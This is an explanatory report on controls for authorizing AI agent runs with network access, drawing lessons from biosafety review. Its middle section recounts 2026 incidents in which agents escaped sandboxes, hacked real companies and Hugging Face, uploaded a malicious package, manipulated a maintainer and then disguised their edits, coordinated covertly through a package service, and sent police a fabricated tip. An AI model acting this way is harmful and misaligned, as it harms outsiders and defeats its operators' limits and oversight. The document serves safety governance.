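# Authorization Controls for Autonomous AI Agent Runs with Network Access

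## What does it mean to authorize an agent run?

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that takes actions toward a goal with little human supervision. It might search the web, run code, edit files or send requests to another company's servers. An agent run is one launch of the agent on a task, or a batch of launches with the same settings. Authorizing a run means deciding, on behalf of the organization accountable for it, whether it may start, which outside systems it may access, what it may do there, and who can stop it.

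Security engineers also use "authorization" more narrowly, to mean the rules a computer system uses to determine what a given user or program may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, uses the word this way. The two senses are connected because a manager's approval has little effect until somebody turns it into settings that a machine enforces.

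*Agent Security RFI*, a 2026 response to NIST from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, contrasts chatbots with agents. People mostly oversee a chatbot without trying, because they have to read each answer to use it. But they let an agent take many actions before it returns to them, and along the way it takes in web pages, code output and other material that nobody has vetted.

### One tool call, there and back

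A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It can express the intent to use a tool, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains, but it needs a harness to carry the intent out. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, passes its actions on and returns the results. (Some products use the word for everything that isn't the model.)

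Suppose an engineer asks an agent whether the newest version of a software library fixes a certain bug. The model might first output text that names a tool for running commands and gives a command to download the library's release notes. This text has no effect on its own. The harness either rejects it or passes it to the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent's actions can affect. The command runs there and tries to connect to the library's server. Network rules outside the sandbox either allow or block this outgoing traffic, called egress. If they allow it, the server sends back the release notes, and the sandbox returns them to the harness, which logs them and adds them to the model's input. The model then produces its next request, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

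Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes a hosted service for running agents on Claude models, gives every such call the same form, in which a tool name and an input go in and a string of text comes back. The harness has no information about what handles the call, which could be a container, a phone or, in Anthropic's example, a Pokémon emulator. This is convenient for engineers, but it means an approver can learn rather little from a list of tool names about what a run can access.

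Some calls never pass through the sandbox's network connection. To post its finding on the company's private issue tracker, for example, the agent needs a credential, meaning a password, key or token by which a server recognizes an account and its rights. In Anthropic's design, the call goes to a proxy, a relay program that fetches the token from a vault, attaches it and contacts the outside service. The token stays out of both the sandbox and the harness. An earlier version of the service kept everything in one container, so code written by the model ran beside the credentials, and a malicious instruction hidden in a web page could expose them just by getting the model to look around its own environment. The newer design is safer, but requests can now leave through either the sandbox's network connection or the proxy, so a review of only the sandbox's network rules misses the second route.

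Permitted services can also give a run internet access that its container lacks, so "no internet access" on an approval form may be accurate only for the container. In its technical report on the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI describes a research environment that gave each run its own container and controlled the network boundary separately. Some workloads were meant to have no internet access, while others needed limited browsing or software downloads. The containers downloaded software from a mirror, an internal server holding copies of public software packages, and browsed through a central web cache. Each was a potential indirect path, a route to the outside through a permitted service that can itself reach other systems, and the mirror became the agents' main way out.

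### Reach and authority

"Network access" covers two privileges that an approver needs to consider separately. Reach is the set of destinations a run can contact. Authority, which comes mostly from keys and accounts, is what the run can do there.

On a site where companies store their code, a run with no account can read the public pages. If the same run has a logged-in engineer's session, it may be able to read the company's private code, delete some of it, or publish a new release under the engineer's name. In both cases, the list of permitted destinations contains only that site.

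Organizations often authorize agents carelessly. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about early agent deployments, describes people sharing their passwords with agents, which makes it hard to tell later who did what. It also describes static API keys, strings that let a program use a service, which tend to give whoever holds them access to the whole service. NIST proposes giving each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system operating it, and short-lived credentials that cover only what the task needs.

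Anthropic is warier of relying on narrow credentials because they build in "an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", and models keep getting more capable. It therefore keeps keys in a vault. The vault prevents a run from copying a key and using it elsewhere, but it doesn't limit what the run can do through the proxy, which attaches the key to any call the tool allows. An organization that wants to limit both theft and misuse needs both the vault and narrow credentials.

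A run can also do harm without any credentials. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes an episode in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports a tip about a homicide, sent to a local police department with the name and contact fields blank. Anyone can submit a public form without a password, so making a run "read-only" requires restricting the kinds of request it can send.

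A run can also acquire authority that nobody gave it. NIST warns that agents may find orphaned credentials, and OpenAI's agents used credentials that other people had left exposed on the public internet. A run with wide reach may therefore end up with more authority than the keys issued at launch gave it.

### Before, during and after

An organization can judge an agent run before it starts, while it is going on, or after it has finished. Approval before launch is a gate, meaning the run cannot start until a person or a program has confirmed a stated condition. With permission prompts, the agent pauses during the run until somebody clicks "allow" or "deny". Review afterwards means reading the record of what the agent did.

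Prompts let a person see the actual action and refuse it, but people tire of them. NIST compares the effect to an attack in which criminals flood someone with login notifications until the victim approves one blindly. A user whose agent asks too often learns to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. One response is to have the user approve a plan of action in advance, so that part of the decision is made closer to launch. Prompts also need a person at the screen, and a batch of a thousand evaluations running overnight is unlikely to have one.

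A live monitor, which is a program that watches a run as it happens and can block an action, end the run or alert a person, can cover some of that gap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that does all three when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The monitor blocks the action before the tool call executes, so in the library example the command would never have reached the sandbox.

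Reviewing a run afterwards depends on having a good log and looking in the right place. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a log that holds every model call, tool call and result, from which a reviewer can reconstruct the whole run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorized access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth case, from January, was discovered only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, of which Claude examined 9.2 million more closely, and found nothing else as severe. This gives some reassurance about what else might be in the logs, but it came too late to protect the organization whose systems a model had entered seven months earlier.

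### What an approver can know at launch

Launch is a useful control point because a reviewer can already check the important choices: the model and its safeguards, the tools, the credentials, the network rules, and the written instructions. The agent has not yet touched anything outside, so refusing a run causes a delay but requires no cleanup. One decision can also cover a large batch of runs, which matters a lot when, as Anthropic notes, testers run cyber evaluations (tests of a model's hacking ability) many thousands of times.

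Some faults are plainly visible before a run starts. In all four of Anthropic's cases, Claude's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open before the model did anything. A test connection from inside the environment would probably have exposed the fault.

However, it takes some work to ensure that the settings are fixed. Anthropic's hosted service creates the sandbox only when the model first needs one, and if it fails, the service creates a replacement from a standard recipe. Because there may be no sandbox to inspect at launch, the approver has to check the recipe instead and trust that nobody can alter it during the run.

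The harder limit is that no one can write down in advance what the agent will do. A reviewer can, at least in principle, read an ordinary program's code and see which servers it contacts, but an agent composes its commands as it runs. Booth and colleagues raise as an open question how to apply least privilege, the principle of granting no more access than a task requires, when the actions required "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

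Repeating a run under the same settings doesn't settle the question of authorization either. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise 43 times with internet access switched on. In nine of those runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. A check for an accidental connection would have found nothing wrong, because the testers had intended the connection. Unexpected actions can also be helpful. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a model that found a loophole in a simulated airline's policy. It failed the test as written but got the customer a better result than the test's designers had thought of.

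The approver consents to a set of limits, and the agent might take any action within them. The cautious policy would be to approve a run only if the organization could accept the worst thing its settings permit. Applied strictly, that would rule out much useful work, since almost any run with a live connection and a working account could do some harm. Most organizations will accept part of that risk and rely on monitoring and a quick way to stop the run for the rest.

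### The runs and the controls

The amount of risk an authorizer accepts depends on the kind of run. Evaluations often run the model without some of the released product's protections so that testers can measure its full abilities. Anthropic points out that cyber evaluations also favor persistence and creative ways around obstacles, which can conflict with keeping the model contained. Training runs increasingly involve tools as well. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, so a monitor that penalizes bad behavior might teach the model to evade the monitor. Anthropic modified its live monitor for training with that danger in mind. Internal coding and research agents usually have more ordinary tasks, but they may use employees' real credentials on the company's real systems.

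Some runs take place on a partner's machines, where an outside tester supplies the harness and sandbox and the laboratory supplies the model. The laboratory can ask for particular network rules but cannot set them. Anthropic had been building containment and monitoring for its internal agents well before its July 2026 disclosures, but concedes that this work missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

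The controls for these runs act at different moments, and several are much older than AI agents. Sorting by risk sends the more dangerous runs to a reviewer. It also allows for a pre-approved class, a kind of run that reviewers examine once and then allow to start without new approval while its settings stay within stated limits. A scope statement sets out a run's targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in writing. An egress allowlist lists the outside destinations a run may contact and blocks all others. Change review examines a proposed change to a system, such as a new tool or a looser network rule, before it takes effect. Two-person approval requires the consent of two authorized people, one of whom may be the requester. Launch checks test whether the run's environment matches the one the approver had in mind. A live monitor takes over once the run begins. It is backed by a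 stop control, commonly called a kill switch, which is any means of halting a run from outside it.

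## What went wrong in the 2026 runs that reached outside systems?

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed four groups of runs in which agents had acted on outside systems in ways nobody had authorized. In the first group, the operators didn't know the internet connection was open. In the second, AISI had opened it on purpose. In the third, OpenAI had blocked the connection, but its agents got through the block. In the fourth, agents with live access acted on real websites in ways their operators had not intended. A control that would have prevented the incidents in one group often would not have prevented those in another.

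Most of what is known comes from the organizations' own reports. All three have also sought review from METR, an independent evaluation organization.

### A connection nobody knew was open

Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability partly in environments built by outside companies. One of them, Irregular, supplied capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The machines had internet access, although Anthropic had approved sealed exercises against fictional targets and its prompt described them to Claude that way. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the connection.

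OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The announcement prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records on July 23. It found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents, spread across six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. It notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27. Neither of the two organizations it managed to reach had noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

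Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim. Irregular had given its fictional company a name that matched a real company's web address. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it worked out that the company was not part of the exercise.

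The remaining run, by Claude Mythos 5, is the most instructive for designing controls because it took so long. By Anthropic's later count, the model reached the real internet at about the 30th of its 1,881 actions. By the 69th, it had settled on uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It did not upload the package until around action 1,400, after trying one email provider after another, looking for a phone number to register with, and looking for money to pay for one. A person or program watching the run would have had more than 1,300 actions in which to notice the plan. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database.

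The fourth incident came to light in August, while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. This brought the total to seven runs, each involving roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The 141,006 runs are those in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's July report does not give the number in which it did, and most may have been properly sealed. Six in 141,006 is therefore not the odds that a model misbehaves when it finds an open connection.

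### How Anthropic changed its account of the cause

In its July report, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment here means that a model reliably acts as its developers intend, including by respecting the limits they set. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, so Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. It said that either company could have checked every path to the internet beforehand, watched the logs in real time, and reviewed transcripts and network records more thoroughly.

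A month later, on August 31, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were not only operational issues. It conceded that it had depended mostly on one safeguard, the way the test environment was set up. It also faulted the models for motivated reasoning and for a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The full revision followed on September 9. The July account had relied largely on the models' written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers then tested whether the evidence the model saw supported that description. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run, one at a time and without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly drew that conclusion following only about 1% of its actions.

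In a second experiment, the researchers replayed the run from a point just before the model committed to the upload, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It abandoned its original route every time only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

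Anthropic concluded that the models had shown "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It also admitted that in July it had drawn firm conclusions about the models' beliefs from their own statements alone.

In the replays, the newest of the three models usually carried on attacking when researchers restarted it from various points in its transcript. This also weakened a hopeful point in the July report, that the model had stopped by itself. Opus 4.7's weakness was instead that it assumed its target was part of the exercise, even though it recognized that the target was a real company. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorized.

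The two accounts are compatible. Anthropic still holds that none of this would have happened had the environments been isolated as intended. The open connection made the incidents possible, and the models' conduct determined how bad they were. For an approver, the revision means that a run's safety cannot depend on the model noticing a failed boundary and stopping. Some kinds of monitor can also fail. Anthropic tested a new one that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 run because the talk of simulation in that reasoning misled the monitor too.

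Newer models do somewhat better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because models that called this version a simulation were correct, unlike in the original exercise.

### Access granted on purpose

AISI's testers knew that their agents were online. They were comparing a new cyber range (a simulated network for hacking exercises) with an existing one, in a total of 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had open internet access so they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker can do. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Virtual machines kept the agents separate from the institute's other systems,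 and no agent tried to break out of them.

AISI had not anticipated that agents would use the connection against people. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged its proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

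The agent also sent real people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 combined runs. This gap suggests that the risk of permitting internet use depends on the model. But the nine Mythos 5 runs are weaker evidence than nine independent tests would be, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, and AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by one agent.

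The behavior began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, and staff ended the runs within about an hour. The evaluation itself had no dedicated monitor. Outside the institute, a human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

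AISI blames its own decisions as well as the agents' persistence. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable. It had not specifically told the agents not to misuse the connection or manipulate people. Faulty prompts also made the task look unsolvable in some runs, although agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed.

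In October, AISI (2026) published a further investigation that treats alignment failures as a contributing cause. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the original exercise. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its human targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, though Mythos 5 stood out.

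This agrees closely with Anthropic's September findings, and it comes from a different team studying a different exercise. The behavior is hard to attribute to the false statement in Anthropic's prompt, because AISI correctly understood the connection and the same model still discounted the evidence in its reasoning.

### A block that the agents got through

OpenAI's setup was the strictest of the four on paper. ExploitGym, the evaluation at the center of the incident, tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It ran in sandboxes that had no direct internet access and that its operators considered secure. But the operators had given the agents access to the internal package service, the software mirror that became the main way out of the sandboxes.

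The trouble started two months before the break-in, when an agent in a May 8 training run needed files it couldn't reach and tried to get to the internet through the package service. The attempt failed but left a file behind. On May 12, another agent used the service to post a note asking for a file it lacked. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. They didn't have to hack the service to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential for it. By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, according to OpenAI, an internal team observed both message-board activity and some of the disallowed access.

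A month later, on June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation and its message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Responders discovered that agents had administrator rights only after heavy use by the agents took the service down on July 4. They took the compromised installation offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws they had found and reported the vulnerability to the service's developer. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

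Agents were back on the public internet the following day, and further unknown flaws in the package service let them keep evading the network controls. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their evaluation tasks. Between July 11 and July 13, they used login credentials that other people had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production server processes and download four private code repositories. They went from running code in one of those processes to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

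Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company a day later, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert about separate agent activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure started the investigation that linked OpenAI's agents to the intrusion. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on July 20 Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' involvement on July 21. Linking the activity that began on July 8 to the intrusion had taken 12 days, and eight weeks had passed since agents first used the package service to get online.

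OpenAI gives a security explanation and an alignment one. On the security side, agents coordinated unexpectedly, exploited unknown flaws, and took indirect paths around the network controls. On the alignment side, OpenAI had trained the main model, an internal research prototype, to be highly persistent. Some evaluation tasks may have been impossible, and training had sometimes rewarded cheating and probing of the surrounding systems. The two explanations overlap because the prototype had been in training while the message board and the route to the internet were both available. OpenAI thinks reinforced habits of improvised communication probably made the message board a more obvious idea during the evaluation.

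OpenAI also describes the incident as an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is hard to fully accept given its own timeline. The flaws exploited in July were new, but agents had been misusing the same service since May, and at least two groups of staff had seen signs of this before the break-in. OpenAI acknowledges that its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board in early July, and that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

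A stricter gate before the July 7 restart might have helped, but checking that the known flaws were fixed would not have been enough, because the agents moved on to other flaws. The reviewers would have had to decide that, after two months of misuse, the service could no longer be trusted.

### Ordinary tasks on real websites

The agents in these three cases were mostly trying to solve hacking exercises, but Anthropic's disclosure of October 9 also covered much more mundane work. The company sorted the behavior into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, working around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in a web-reading tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic rated all of this as significantly less severe than its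 earlier incidents, with minimal real-world impact. Outsiders can only partly check that judgment because the company withheld names and many details, in part at the affected organizations' request.

The false police tip is the best documented example. Anthropic had given Claude Haiku 4.5 the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to its report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal data or making any "destructive" submission, but they did not rule out submitting forms. One page was about a real unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site contained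 no description of the perpetrator.

Leaving the name and contact fields blank at least fit the rule against giving personal data. An agent could follow most of that list and still send the police false evidence, because the list named particular harms and its one general term, "destructive", left the model to judge whether a fabricated tip counted.

According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the model sent the tip on July 18 and Anthropic found it in its logs on September 28, 72 days later. The police department had not acted on the tip because its email notification had gone to spam. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic had started its first large transcript review five days after the tip, but that review covered cyber evaluations, and the run in which the model sent the tip was not one.

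Agents also filed 20 applications for nonimmigrant visas on the State Department's website, as Stan (2026) reported on October 10 in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) adds that the applications were incomplete and that the agents filed them after practice environments had failed to load. In December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dated one application to May and the other 19 to August. The State Department had processed none of them when Anthropic's reviewers discovered the activity.

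Two simple precautions might have prevented most of these filings. If the runs had ended when the practice site failed to load, the agents would have had no reason to use the real one. And if somebody had caught the application in May, they would have had about three months to prevent the rest.

Anthropic attributed the police tip to the gap in its instructions. It went further than rewriting them and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior.

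### The control each case lacked

No person or program assigned to watch the run raised the alarm in any of the four cases. Searches of old transcripts revealed Anthropic's, a general network alert revealed AISI's, and an alert about other activity, combined with what the victim already knew, revealed OpenAI's. Live monitoring would probably have shortened all four. In tests, Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behavior from its cyber incidents. OpenAI found that the automatic reviewer in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Both companies ran their tests with the benefit of hindsight. Since a live monitor would have helped in every case, the last column of the table gives the other control whose absence mattered most.

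| Case | Access approved | Access in practice | Time to discovery | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on a partner's machines | None | Open internet, by mistake | Up to three months for the first three incidents, about seven for the fourth | A test of the network boundary before launch |
| AISI | Open internet, partly for downloading tools | Open internet, as approved | Three days | A fresh decision on access as models became more capable |
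| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No direct internet, but a shared package service | Internet access through flaws in that service | 12 days from July 8, though staff had seen earlier misuse in May | A second, independent barrier, and a duty to report early signs to someone able to halt the runs |
| Anthropic, on real websites | Live websites, with a list of forbidden acts (police tip) | Public forms, including government ones | 72 days for the police tip | A technical block on submitting forms |

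## Which runs need approval, and what can biosafety review teach?

An organization that launches thousands of agent runs can't have senior staff study each one, so it needs a rule for deciding which runs get close attention and which can start without it. Biologists have had a rule of this kind since 1976, when, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, an advisory committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published guidelines for experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA together. The guidelines required institutions that received NIH funding to set up an institutional biosafety committee, a local body that reviews certain research, in many cases before it may begin.

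*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviews the rules of several dangerous industries for lessons on how AI companies might govern the models they use internally. It gives biological agents some of the closest attention because the harm they cause, like harm from AI, can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. It recommends tiered access to the most advanced models and a board to oversee their internal use. Those tiers would determine who may use a model, but an approver also needs a way to sort the runs.

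### How NIH sorts experiments

The latest amendment to the current guidelines (NIH, 2024) took effect in September 2024. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would apply six months after NIH publishes a final version. NIH was taking comments until October 19, so on that timetable the 2024 rules would stay in force until at least April 2027.

A researcher can start exempt work without registering it with the committee. The exemption covers DNA that isn't inside any cell or virus, and many experiments with standard laboratory strains of bacteria and yeast. For other low-risk work, the researcher only has to file a signed registration document when the experiment starts, and the committee reviews it afterwards. This applies to creating genetically modified mice that need only basic containment, and to any experiment that fits no other category.

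Most experiments that modify disease-causing organisms need the committee's approval before they begin, as do cultures larger than ten liters and many experiments on whole animals. Transferring recombinant DNA into human research participants requires the committee's approval and any other applicable regulatory permissions.

A few experiments need national approval on top of the committee's. NIH's science policy office must approve work with genes for extremely potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin. The NIH director must approve giving a microbe a drug resistance that it isn't known to acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control. Before the director decides, the proposal must appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for at least 15 days of public comment. If a later proposal is equivalent to one the director has approved, NIH staff can let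 it skip the director's review. A newer federal policy, summarized in NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, bans two broad categories of the riskiest research.

The tiers mostly list kinds of experiment, so a researcher can usually find the right one quickly, without estimating the probability of harm. Lists leave gaps, however, and NIH admits that its guidelines "cannot anticipate every possible situation". Under the guidelines, an experiment that fits both the exempt list and the list requiring committee approval counts as exempt. Copying that rule for agent runs would be dangerous because people can describe the same run in several ways. If a run fits more than one tier, the stricter tier should apply.

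### Matching containment to risk

The tier determines who must approve an experiment. Laboratory containment is a separate decision, which starts from the organism. NIH sorts organisms into four risk groups by the harm they do to healthy adults. Group 1 organisms aren't associated with disease. Group 2 organisms cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable or preventable. Groups 3 and 4 cause serious or lethal disease, but treatment or prevention may exist for group 3 and usually doesn't for group 4. Laboratories have four biosafety levels, each combining working practices, safety equipment and building features. Level 4 is the strictest.

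The committee bases the biosafety level on both the organism's risk group and what the researcher will do with it. Laboratories can grow dengue virus at level 2, but NIH recommends stricter containment for infecting animals with it. Handling blood samples containing HIV also calls for level 2. Concentrating the virus calls for level 3 practices and equipment in a level 2 facility, and producing it in industrial volumes calls for a full level 3 facility.

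The most useful idea for agents is probably that risk depends on how a model is run as well as on the model itself. The same model may be safe enough to run once in a sealed container but not 200 times with a company's credentials. NIH concedes that risk assessment is "ultimately a subjective process", but with few exceptions, a local committee can't lower an experiment's containment without NIH's approval.

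### The committee and its paperwork

A committee has at least five members, who together must be able to judge the safety of the research and any risk to public health. At least two must have no other connection to the institution and must represent the surrounding community. An institution that does this research at level 3 or 4 must also appoint a biological safety officer, who sits on the committee, inspects laboratories and investigates accidents. Members may not help review a project they work on or have a direct financial interest in, except to provide information.

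NIH relaxes the financial rule for companies that follow the guidelines voluntarily. Their inside committee members may review a project they stand to profit from, as long as they don't work on it. AI laboratories would probably need the same exception, since their employees often hold shares. The exception doesn't cover outside members, which makes their role more important. In the 2026 incidents, the risk fell on a police department, volunteer software maintainers and other companies, and none of them had a say in approving the runs.

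Researchers submit a registration document to the committee for work that needs its approval in advance. They describe the source of the DNA, the inserted sequences, the organisms that will carry them, whether they will try to make those organisms produce a foreign protein (and if so, which one), and how the laboratory will contain the work. The researcher proposes a containment level, and the committee makes its own assessment.

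Posted minutes give some idea of how closely committees read these documents. In minutes from Dickinson College (2025), a committee told a researcher that a project belonged in the notice tier, not the stricter one the researcher had picked. It also asked how the genetic material would get into the cells, because the paperwork used the terms for two different methods. In Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2025), the reviewers wanted a researcher to remove "vague language like 'such as'". A scope statement for an agent run could use the same edit, because if it permits "sites such as GitHub", the approver can't say afterwards which sites they approved.

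Researchers must also submit later changes, such as a new source of DNA. The University of Alabama accepts amendments for minor revisions, but requires a separate submission for new research objectives, organisms, procedures, staff or locations. It also doesn't allow one approval to cover several unrelated projects. For an agent run, the equivalent changes would be a new model, tool, credential or network rule, or a sharp increase in the number of copies of the agent.

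Researchers can still start work before it has been reviewed. At Rosalind Franklin University (2025), a researcher had started using bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, although her protocol didn't include them. A colleague on the committee judged the risk to be low and let her continue without a vote. The colleague was probably right about the biology, but the assessment came after the work had begun, and the delay did no harm only because the change itself was harmless.

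### How well do the committees work?

It is hard to tell whether biosafety committees prevent accidents, because most of the evidence concerns their staffing, speed and record-keeping. *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), a news article on GMWatch, reports that a critic evaluated 218 committees by how they responded to his request for minutes. He concluded that institutions were ill prepared to review research with possible military or terrorist uses. NIH and the committees replied that many universities had misunderstood broadly written rules. Neither argument shows much about safety, since a committee can lose its minutes and still review experiments well.

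Surveys have a similar limit. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* describes a 2024 survey to which about half of the biosafety professionals (541 of 1,096) responded. Its questions about effectiveness measured the opinions of people who run the system. Staffing figures are more concrete. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs* reports on a national survey in which 57% of institutions had at least one full-time employee supporting the biosafety committee, compared with 86% for the committees that oversee animal research and 85% for those that oversee research on people. Most biosafety committees were nonetheless reviewing more than NIH requires.

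The best evidence on how long biosafety review takes comes from a single campus, Indiana University Bloomington. Its *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* covers the year to June 2024. New protocols took a median of 57 days when the full committee reviewed them and 26 days when the biosafety officer did. Amendments took a median of 39 days with the committee and 4 with the officer. The report doesn't give the unit, but it is evidently days. The officer handled 345 of the 375 submissions completed that year.

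The two routes probably handle different kinds of work, so the gap doesn't measure how much time the committee wastes. The committee's own review took less than half of the average time for a new protocol, and much of the rest may have been researchers revising their documents. The full committee copes with volume by reviewing only about one submission in twelve itself. Minutes from Indiana University (2025) show members looking over the items approved outside the full committee, then voting on major amendments to the riskier projects.

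Outsiders can now check some of this. Under NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), institutions must post the approved minutes of every committee meeting held since June 1, 2025, with any permitted redactions, and NIH posts the members' names. Before that, people had to ask for the minutes. The draft policy would add public incident reports, which should be more informative because readers could compare what a committee approved with what later went wrong.

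The draft would also change the tiers. According to NIH (2026), the current rules don't permit delegated review, in which one member or a small group approves research for the whole committee. The draft would allow it for minor amendments and several low-risk classes of experiment, with each approval reported to the full committee. Researchers could also no longer start work just by notifying the committee, so all research the draft covers would need approval before it begins. NIH seems to have decided that a quick check before the work starts is better than a full review afterward. That seems right for agent runs, particularly since a program can do the quick check in seconds.

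### Five factors for sorting agent runs

The cut-offs in the illustrative scheme below are invented. An organization that wanted to use the scheme would have to adjust them based on its own runs and mistakes.

Reach is where a run can connect, and authority is what it can do there. Reversibility is whether the organization could undo the effects without outside help. Capability is what the model can do, especially under reduced safeguards (without some of the released product's protections). The number of copies matters because more copies make a rare failure more likely. If one run in a thousand does something harmful, a batch of 200 has about an 18% chance of at least one harmful run, assuming the copies fail independently. OpenAI's agents were not independent, because they left notes for one another.

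| Factor | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Nothing outside the sandbox, directly or through a permitted service | A short list of destinations, or a service that fetches from outside | The open internet |
| Authority | Reading only, with no credentials | Narrow, short-lived credentials, or the ability to submit public forms | Broad credentials, or the means to open accounts or spend money |
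| Reversibility | Deleting the sandbox removes every effect | The organization can undo the effects on its own systems | Effects on outsiders that the organization can't undo |
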